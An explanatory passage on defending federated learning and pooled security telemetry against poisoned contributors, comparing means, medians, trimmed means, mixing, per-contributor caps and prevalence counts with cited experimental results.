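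A wrong label can change the direction of an update but cannot make it arbitrarily large. In softmax regression, a simple classifier, each example changes a class's weights in proportion to the example's features times the gap between the label (0 or 1) and the predicted probability. That gap is at most 1, even when the label is wrong.

Peng and colleagues compare gradients, which give the direction and size of the change that a contributor's data imply. Let ξ be the largest distance between an honest contributor's gradient and the honest average, A the largest such distance for a poisoned contributor, and δ the share of poisoned contributors. After long training, the remaining error is at most of the order of

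δ²A² for the mean, and ρ²ξ² for a robust rule

where ρ describes how far the rule's result can lie from the honest average, relative to the most distant honest contributor. If honest contributors are alike, ξ is small and a robust rule has the better bound. If every contributor holds a different class, A is of the same order as ξ, and the mean has the better bound.

No robust rule can have a ρ below δ/(1 − 2δ) when up to a third of contributors are poisoned. With one poisoned contributor in ten, that limit is 0.125, so the lowest possible bound is 0.016ξ², compared with 0.01A² for the mean. For the trimmed mean, the proof guarantees only a ρ of 1.125, which gives a bound of 1.27ξ². These are upper bounds, so the trimmed mean may do much better.

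Peng and colleagues also prove that any method that cannot tell who is poisoned has an error of at least the order of δ² times the smaller of A² and ξ². The example with ten numbers shows why some error is unavoidable. Suppose two of the ten contributors are dishonest. If they sent the tens, the honest average is 0, and if they sent two of the zeros, it is 2.5. Any rule based only on the ten numbers gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least 1.25 in one of them. If the tens are false, the median is exactly right and the mean is wrong by 2. If the tens are genuine, the median is wrong by 2.5 and the mean by 0.5.

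In their experiments, ten contributors trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits. One of them relabelled each digit b as 9 − b in none, some or all of its examples. The parameter β controlled how evenly the digits were spread across contributors. At β = 0.01, a single contributor typically held nearly all the examples of a digit. The table gives the accuracy of the mean, the trimmed mean and LFighter, a screening method similar to AUROR that clusters the updates and discards a suspect cluster.

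| Spread of digits (β) | Labels flipped | Mean | Trimmed mean | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, fairly even | none | 94.4% | 94.3% | 94.2% |
| 5 | all | 94.2% | 93.7% | 94.4% |
| 0.1 | none | 94.1% | 91.3% | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | all | 83.3% | 80.5% | 94.5% |
| 0.03 | none | 94.3% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| 0.03 | all | 83.1% | 75.1% | 94.0% |
| 0.01, very uneven | none | 94.6% | 80.1% | 86.8% |
| 0.01 | all | 85.1% | 72.6% | 81.6% |

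When the digits were spread most unevenly across contributors and no labels were flipped, the trimmed mean was 14.5 percentage points less accurate than the mean. Peng and colleagues' trimmed mean drops only the highest and lowest values, but that is enough to remove a digit's signal when only one contributor has examples of it.

When all the labels were then flipped, the mean lost 9.5 points and the trimmed mean lost 7.5, but the trimmed mean had already lost more than 9.5 points on honest data. LFighter beat the mean by 11 points when β was 0.1 or 0.03 and all the labels were flipped, so the claim in the paper's title holds only for some combinations of spread and attack.

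The result does not extend to attackers who can send any update, because A then has no limit. Suppose one of the eight contributors that sent 0 turns dishonest. If the lowest update it can send is −10, it can lower the mean only from 2 to 1, so half of the rare signal remains. If it sends −1,000, the mean falls to −98, while the median stays at 0. An operator cannot easily tell whether a contributor trained on wrong labels or invented its update, so an operator who relies on the mean needs some other way to limit the size of updates.

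### Anomaly detection on radio sensors

*Studying the Robustness of Anti-adversarial Federated Learning Models Detecting Cyberattacks* (Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2022) tested these rules on an actual anomaly detector. The detector monitors small Raspberry Pi computers that measure radio signals for a public network, and looks for malware that falsifies the measurements. Every 50 seconds, the researchers recorded 75 kinds of internal activity, such as processor and memory use. They divided the recordings from three device types among 12 simulated contributors, four per type, and trained an autoencoder on normal activity.

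With the plain mean and no dishonest contributors, the detector flagged every recording of six of the eight attacks. It flagged at most 6% of recordings of the other two, which resemble normal activity. Its average sensitivity across all eight was about 76%. It wrongly flagged 0% to 4% of normal recordings, depending on the device and its software version.

The researchers then made up to a third of the contributors dishonest and compared the mean, the median and two trimmed means, which dropped one or two values at each end. In one attack, dishonest contributors trained on recordings of attacks as if they were normal. With the plain mean, one such contributor in 12 lowered the F1 score to below 0.70 on every device type, and four made the detector useless. The median did best overall. It kept the score above 0.60 with two dishonest contributors, and above 0.80 with four if those four were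 Raspberry Pi 3s.

These scores are hard to interpret because attacks made up 80% of the test recordings. A detector that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 0.89, which is higher than the working detector's score of about 0.86, calculated from its sensitivity and false alarms. If the test recordings were the same, a detector scoring below 0.70 found at most about two thirds of attacks, and one scoring above 0.80 found at least two thirds. The median therefore preserved some sensitivity, but the number of false alarms that came with it can't be determined from the scores.

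In another attack, dishonest contributors tried to cancel out the model. Contributors in this system send whole models instead of changes, so against 12 honest contributors, six attackers could bring the sum to zero by each sending the last model multiplied by −2. The attackers also reported alarm thresholds between a million and a billion.

The server was meant to discard any threshold more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean of all thresholds, then use the largest one left. Masking can defeat this check. Suppose 12 honest thresholds are close to zero and two attackers report 900 million and 300 million. The larger number inflates the standard deviation so much that the smaller one lies only 0.9 standard deviations from the mean. The server discards 900 million but adopts 300 million, which is too high for anything to trigger an alarm.

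The detector withstood only one attacker of this kind with the plain mean, but it still worked very well against six with the median. A median of the model's parameters could not have corrected a false threshold, so the researchers probably took the median of the thresholds too.

The results were different for a classifier trained on labelled attacks from the same devices. When dishonest contributors flipped their labels, the plain mean lost little on average, which fits Peng and colleagues' theory. A trimmed mean did best. The median performed poorly, particularly on the Raspberry Pi 3, and sometimes improved when a few contributors became dishonest. Only four of the 12 contributors were Raspberry Pi 3s, and their activity was very different from the newer models', so a median could easily exclude what they had learned. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues suggest this explains the median's weak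 results when attackers tried to cancel the classifier. But the median worked well for the autoencoder, which had the same minority of devices, so an uneven mix of contributors does not always make the median perform poorly.

### Recent tests on network traffic

In *PVBRF-ID*, Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026) simulated ten oilfield sites that learn together to tell normal network traffic from 14 kinds of attack. Training together improved detection of rare attacks. For example, a model trained at one site had 73% sensitivity to man-in-the-middle attacks, in which an intruder secretly relays traffic between two parties, while joint training with the plain mean reached 100%.

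The next table compares the mean with a trimmed mean, which drops the three highest and three lowest of the ten values, and with multi-Krum, which keeps the seven updates closest to their neighbours. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for all 15 classes, so a rare attack counts as much as a common one.

| Attack | Mean | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.690 |
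| Two sites change every label to the next class | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.686 |
| Two sites label all attacks as normal | 0.689 | 0.675 | 0.687 |
| Two sites reverse their updates and multiply them by four | 0.091 | 0.650 | 0.686 |
| Three sites send large updates designed to increase the error | 0.046 | 0.597 | 0.693 |

The false labels did little damage under any rule, while arbitrary updates ruined the model trained with the mean. On honest data, trimming lowered the score by only 0.016, much less than in the most uneven digit experiment. The sites differed, but most classes probably appeared at several of them. Aljumaily and colleagues do not break the trimmed mean's score down by class, so the average could hide a larger loss on one rare attack.

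With no attacker present, Multi-Krum accepted 93.5% of updates from the most typical third of sites and 40.7% from the most unusual third. Aljumaily and colleagues point out that the excluded sites are the ones with rare attacks.

The mean was vulnerable to a backdoor attack that its overall score did not reveal. Two sites added a marker to half of their attack records and labelled those records as normal. The mean's macro-F1 stayed at 0.693, but the model classified every marked attack as normal. The trimmed mean let through only 5.4% of marked attacks. Multi-Krum let through all of them in half of the runs and almost none in the other half. The dishonest sites sent updates of ordinary size, as Peng and colleagues' poisoned contributors do. A bound on average error does little to protect an operator from an attacker who needs only one kind of attack to go unnoticed.

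A median does not necessarily miss rare attacks if contributors have similar data. Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, split network records at random among ten contributors and combined their updates with a coordinate-wise median. Without an attacker, sensitivity to the worst-detected of nine attack categories was 75% of the sensitivity to the best-detected.

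They then added random noise to protect the privacy of individual records. With the strongest noise, the ratio fell to 20%. The model found 52.5% of attacks in the Shellcode category and only one of the five in the Worms category. With weaker noise, it found at least four of the five Worms attacks. Tory and colleagues attribute the loss to combining noise with robust aggregation. However, they did not measure the plain mean's sensitivity to each category, so noise alone may explain most of the loss.

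The mean does not guarantee good results on rare attacks either. *PROTEAN* (2025) describes how a shared model can become biased against rare classes when they are scarce in local training data. In its method, contributors also exchange a prototype, or typical representation, of each attack class. This raised accuracy on rare attacks to over 80% at sites where a rival method did badly, but the comparison involved no poisoning. If only one or two contributors have seen an attack, a dishonest contributor could presumably send a false prototype for it, with few honest ones to counter it.

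### Averaging contributors before taking a median

To handle differences among contributors, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, assign the contributors to groups at random, average the updates in each group, and apply a robust rule to the group averages. These averages differ less from one another than the individual updates do, so the rule discards less honest information. Karimireddy and colleagues report a proof of convergence and experiments in which the method withstood difficult attacks.

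In the example with eight zeros and two tens, groups of two give five averages. The tens usually fall into different groups, so the averages are 5, 5, 0, 0 and 0. The median is still 0, but a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end gives 1.67. With two groups of five, the median equals the plain mean, which is 2, and one dishonest contributor can move it without limit.

Grouping weakens protection because one dishonest contributor can spoil a whole group's average. If two of the ten contributors (20%) are dishonest, they can spoil two of the five groups (40%). *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) makes this objection and adds that random grouping sometimes fails to make the averages more alike. In one draw out of nine, the two tens land in the same group and the trimmed mean is 0 again. An attacker can do the most damage in such rounds.

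*Fixing by Mixing* proposes *nearest-neighbour mixing* instead. If up to *f* contributors may be dishonest, the server replaces each update with the average of all the updates except the *f* farthest from it. It then applies a robust rule to these averages. In the paper's experiments, this gave a consistently smaller error than random grouping.

If the operator of the ten-contributor system allows for one dishonest contributor, each zero becomes the average of eight zeros and one ten, or 1.11. Each ten becomes 2.22, and the median rises from 0 to 1.11. If the operator allows for two, the zeros and the median stay at 0. In this example, the rare signal affects the median only if more contributors send it than the operator expects to be dishonest.

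Operators can also train a separate model for each group of similar contributors, which the spectrum-sensor experiments suggest could help. An autoencoder trained only on newer Raspberry Pis flagged all normal activity on a Raspberry Pi 3 as anomalous, but models transferred well between newer devices with different amounts of memory. A median across only the four Raspberry Pi 3s would keep patterns that all four share. But two dishonest contributors would be enough to corrupt it, while corrupting a median across all 12 devices would take six.

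Aljumaily and colleagues compare each contribution with a trusted update rather than with other contributions. Their servers calculate the trusted update from 1,500 trusted records and reject any contribution that is too large or points too far away from it. With suitable settings, the servers accepted over 99% of updates from both typical and unusual sites. Macro-F1 was 0.708 on honest data and 0.696 when two sites reversed their updates. But the trusted records included known attacks, which an operator looking for new kinds of attack would not have. The method also failed to stop the backdoor, because the poisoned updates were small and pointed in much the same direction as the trusted one.

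## Capping or counting contributors instead of taking a median

A sum keeps the reports of the few contributors who have seen a rare event, but it needs some limit on what a dishonest contributor can add. The simplest limit is a cap. The operator chooses a number t, and any count above t enters the sum as t:

capped count = min(c₁(e), t) + min(c₂(e), t) + … + min(cₙ(e), t)

Winsorising also reduces the largest values, but it sets the limit from the neighbouring values, so two colluding contributors can raise that limit. Under a fixed cap of 10, an event that two computers report three times each keeps its full count of six, whereas the median over thousands of computers would be zero.

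### Choosing the cap

A cap causes errors in both directions. It lowers the sum by cutting off the part of each honest count x above t, while m dishonest contributors can raise the sum by up to t each. The error in the honest total is therefore at most

(sum of max(0, x − t) over the honest contributors) + m × t

Raising the cap by one restores one event from each honest contributor above it but also admits m more false events. This lowers the bound as long as more than m honest contributors exceed the cap, so the bound is smallest when about m of them exceed it, regardless of how large their counts are.

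Suppose eight honest computers report 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 20 and 60 launches of a program, 108 in all, and the operator wants to allow for two dishonest computers.

| Cap | Honest computers above it | Honest launches cut off | Most that two dishonest computers can add | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 92 | 4 | 96 |
| 5 | 4 | 74 | 10 | 84 |
| 8 | 2 | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| 20 | 1 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
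| 40 | 1 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

Every cap from 8 to 20 gives the same error bound of 80, the sum of the two largest honest counts. The actual error is smaller because capping honest counts lowers the pooled count, while dishonest reports raise it. With a cap of 20, the pooled count lies between 68 and 108 whatever the dishonest computers report, so its error is at most 40.

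In practice the operator can't tell which reports are honest. One solution is to set the cap at the (2m + 1)th largest count in the whole pool, which here is the fifth largest of ten. If the two dishonest computers each report a million launches, the cap is 8. If they report zero to lower the cap, it is 5, and the bound rises only from 80 to 84.

The formula also assumes that a missing launch does as much harm as a false one. In a detector of rare events, missing launches cause false alarms and false launches hide attacks. An operator who considers a false launch w times as harmful as a missing one can replace m × t with w × m × t, which lowers the cap until about w × m honest contributors exceed it.

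### The same trade-off in differential privacy

Amin, Kulesza and colleagues (2019), in *Bounding User Contributions*, derived the same formula for a different purpose. *Differential privacy* adds random noise to a result so that nobody can tell with confidence whether a particular person's data went into it. The noise has to hide the largest contribution that anyone could make, so without a cap a sum would need infinite noise. With a cap T, the average size of the noise is T/ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The expected error is then at most

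T/ε + (sum of max(0, x − T) over the users)

This is the earlier bound with 1/ε in place of m, and the best cap is the kth largest contribution, where k is 1/ε rounded up. For ε = 0.5, the table of eight computers applies unchanged and the best cap is 20.

Amin and colleagues tested the rule on 20 million film ratings from 138,000 users by privately estimating the total number of ratings. They compared it with caps at the median and the 95th percentile of users' contributions, averaging the error over 1,000 runs. Each fixed percentile worked well for one value of ε and poorly for others. About 6,900 users exceed a cap at the 95th percentile, so by the formula that cap is right only if ε is about 1/6,900. Similarly, a cap at the median honest count would suit only an operator who expects half as many dishonest contributors as honest ones.

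The parallel is incomplete because an operator chooses ε but has to guess m. Noise is also as likely to lower a count as to raise it, while an attacker chooses the direction.

Amin and colleagues also studied capping in model training, where each user may supply many examples. Capping did not harm the average if all users had similar data, because the remaining examples still represented everyone. In simulations with very unequal users, the best cap affected only two to eight of them. But if a few users supply a fixed share of the data, collecting more does not remove the error. The operator must either add enough noise to hide those users or suppress most of what they send.

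Caps against poisoning have the same limitation. In the pool of 247 computers, one honest computer supplied 5.6 million launches, a quarter of the total. A cap that protects the total volume against a single dishonest computer can therefore be no lower than 5.6 million, the largest honest count. In a pool ten times as large, if one honest computer still supplied a quarter of the launches, the lowest possible cap would still be a quarter of the total.

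Liu, Suresh and colleagues (2022) later extended the method from one total to tables of counts in *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy*. They proved that for a table of d items, a cap at the d/ε-th largest user total gives at most twice the error of the best possible cap. They also designed a method for tables whose items are not known in advance, such as all the words people type. The next table gives this method's total error as a share of the true total, for four ways of choosing the cap.

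| Data | Best cap | Cap chosen privately | 90th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users with similar data, 100 items | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Simulated users with different data, 100 items | 1.8% | 2.2% | 16.9% | 69.6% |
| Words in tweets, 100 items | 0.8% | 2.9% | 27.4% | 60.3% |
| Words in tweets, 1,000 items | 12.5% | 14.8% | 27.0% | 59.1% |

When users were alike, even a cap at the median lost little. When they differed, it discarded most of the data.

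The privacy guarantee makes the method poorly suited to detecting rare events. For items not known in advance, Liu and colleagues delete every item whose noisy count falls below a threshold, because a very rare item could identify the person who supplied it. With their settings, a cap of 10 and a pool of 3,149 computers, that threshold would be about 114. The five launches that Marchal and colleagues attacked all had honest totals of 24 or less. An operator who only wants protection from poisoning can use the cap without the noise or the deletion.

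A cap can also distort the values themselves. Rameshwar and Tandon (2025), in *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation*, found the rule with the smallest worst-case error for a mean when users supply different numbers of records. It pulls the values of the largest contributors towards the middle of the permitted range. In their experiments, its average error was much lower than with the strategy of Amin and colleagues, but it can hide anomalies. If readings run from 0 to 100 and one sensor supplies five times as many as the contributor at the cut-off, the rule confines all that sensor's readings to between 40 and 60. A detector that monitored the adjusted readings could never receive a 95 from that sensor. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) objects that a cap cuts off the tail of the data, "where it may be most anomalous or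 interesting".

### Caps on process-launch counts

Marchal and colleagues did not test PLD with a cap or a count of distinct computers, so the effect of either rule on its sensitivity is unknown. The published counts do allow some calculations.

In one attack on the median, three honest computers reported 1, 8 and 15 launches of cabarc.exe by cmd.exe, and five dishonest ones reported 19,198 each. If each computer's count for a pair of programs is capped at 10, the honest reports add up to 19 and the false ones to 50, for a pooled count of 69. Without the cap, the plain sum is 96,014, and the median rule gave 153,584. The cap still works when dishonest computers outnumber honest ones, because it limits each computer separately.

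The same cap would also count a server's 50,000 launches of a maintenance program as 10. Shrinking the counts of common pairs makes rare pairs look more ordinary, as it did with the median and trimming. A separate cap for each pair would avoid much of this, but the formula sets the cap to zero for any pair with no more than m honest reporters. With m = 5, the bound for the cabarc.exe launch is 24 with a cap of zero and 55 with a cap of 10. But a cap of zero makes the launch indistinguishable from one that nobody has ever seen, so the operator would have to set a minimum cap by judgement.

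Alternatively, the operator can cap each computer's total volume by scaling down any contribution above a limit. With a limit of 100,000 launches, the largest computer's share of the earlier pool would fall from 25% to about 0.6%, if no other computer exceeded the limit. Unlike equal weights, this cap doesn't give extra weight to computers that report few launches. But it would not stop an attack that needs only 410 false launches, and a cap on each pair would not stop an attacker who reports thousands of different rare pairs.

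Liu and colleagues keep a random sample of each user's records, which limits the total, the count of each item and the number of different items at once. If the operator kept at most 1,000 launches from each computer, any particular launch from a computer that honestly reported 93,423 would have about a 1% chance of being kept, so the operator would lose most of the rare ones. An attacker could send only the 410 false launches, and the operator would keep them all.

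### Counting computers instead of launches

The strictest useful cap is one event per contributor. The pooled count is then the number of contributors that reported the event, and dividing it by the total number of contributors gives the event's *prevalence*. If three of 3,149 computers report an event, its prevalence is 0.10%. If five dishonest computers join and report it, the prevalence rises to 8 in 3,154, or 0.25%, however many times each reports it. Raising it to 1% would take 29 dishonest computers.

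This protection depends on the detector's threshold. If the detector flags events below 1%, the five dishonest computers can't keep the event from being flagged. If it flags only events below 0.1%, one dishonest computer can, because it brings the count to four reporters in 3,150, or 0.13%.

Prevalence ignores repetition, which is sometimes the only sign of an attack. In the office with ten computers, every computer recorded at least two failed logins, so the prevalence was already 100% before anyone tried to guess a password. Sixty attempts on one computer would not have changed it. If an intruder uses a rare tool thousands of times on one machine, the tool still counts once. An operator who cares about repetition needs a second detector for volume.

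The reverse problem affects small groups. If only five of 3,149 computers, all used by accountants, run a program each day, its prevalence is 0.16%, and a detector that flags anything below 1% will flag it every day. Its prevalence would be 25% if measured only among the finance department's 20 computers, but one computer sending false reports from that department could then give any event a prevalence of 5%.

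Giving each contributor equal weight can also change what a statistic measures. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes a private query system that averages each user's values, then averages those averages. If one user makes a single login attempt, which fails, and another makes 99, which all succeed, the overall failure rate is 1%, but the average of the two users' rates is 50%. The paper notes that such gaps can be large, although it reports no significant bias in practical use.

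### Prevalence and caps in deployed systems

Microsoft Defender, the security software built into Windows, has an optional rule that blocks executable files "unless they meet a prevalence, age, or trusted list criterion" (Microsoft, *Attack surface reduction rules reference*). Prevalence here presumably means how common a file is among Microsoft's customers.

A US defence configuration guide, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Defender AV must audit executable files from running* (2026), requires administrators to run the rule in audit mode. The industry benchmark in Tenable's *CIS Microsoft Intune for Windows 11 v4.0.0 L1* also recommends audit mode but accepts blocking. According to the benchmark, organisations may find blocking too strict, and the logs from audit mode still help staff who search for intruders.

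Counting contributors can work against small groups. *Block Executable Files with Prevalence Age or Trusted List Criteria*, a guide for administrators, warns that the rule it describes may block a company's own programs because few people outside the company have them. The guide's remedy is a list of trusted files or folders, but an intruder could get around the rule by placing a malicious file in a trusted folder.

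Caps are common in differentially private statistics. *Click Without Compromise* (2024), a proposal for measuring online advertising, recalculates its cap daily from a percentile of users' contributions. The Wikimedia Foundation has published daily page views by country with differential privacy since June 2023, according to *Publishing Wikipedia usage data with strong privacy guarantees* (2023). In an earlier discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker, staff considered a daily limit per person, such as five page views. They noted that other organisations commonly set such limits, but that Wikimedia would struggle to enforce one because it doesn't track its readers. Triedman (2022), in *Publishing Wikipedia Project Usage Data with Strong Privacy Protections and without Tracking*, called any such limit "at best approximate". The staff's alternative was to hide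 each page view instead of each person, which protects heavy readers less.

### Fake contributors

A cap limits each contributor to t events, and prevalence limits each one to a single vote, but neither limits how many contributors an attacker can control. Under a cap, an attacker who needs V false events has to control V/t contributors, which is easy if registration is free and automatic. If a pool had 3,149 honest computers, an attacker who added 3,149 fake ones could give any event a prevalence of at least 50%.

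Both rules therefore depend on how much an identity costs, and Marchal and colleagues recommend estimating what a likely attacker can afford. If a licence for one computer cost $50, the 29 computers needed for a prevalence of 1% would cost $1,450, which is little to someone hoping for a ransom from a large company. The operator could raise the price by counting customers instead of computers, so that 29 licences bought by one customer count once. But an honest company with 2,000 computers would also count once, which would make its ordinary programs look rarer.

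Authentication stops an attacker from inventing computers or reporting under someone else's name, but it does not help when the attacker has taken over a genuine computer with valid credentials. Authentication also requires the operator to know who its contributors are. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* describes the same problem with privacy caps, which an operator can enforce only by keeping personal identifiers that it could otherwise delete. A service that collects data anonymously does not hold those identifiers, so it cannot tell whether a thousand connections come from a thousand people or from one.
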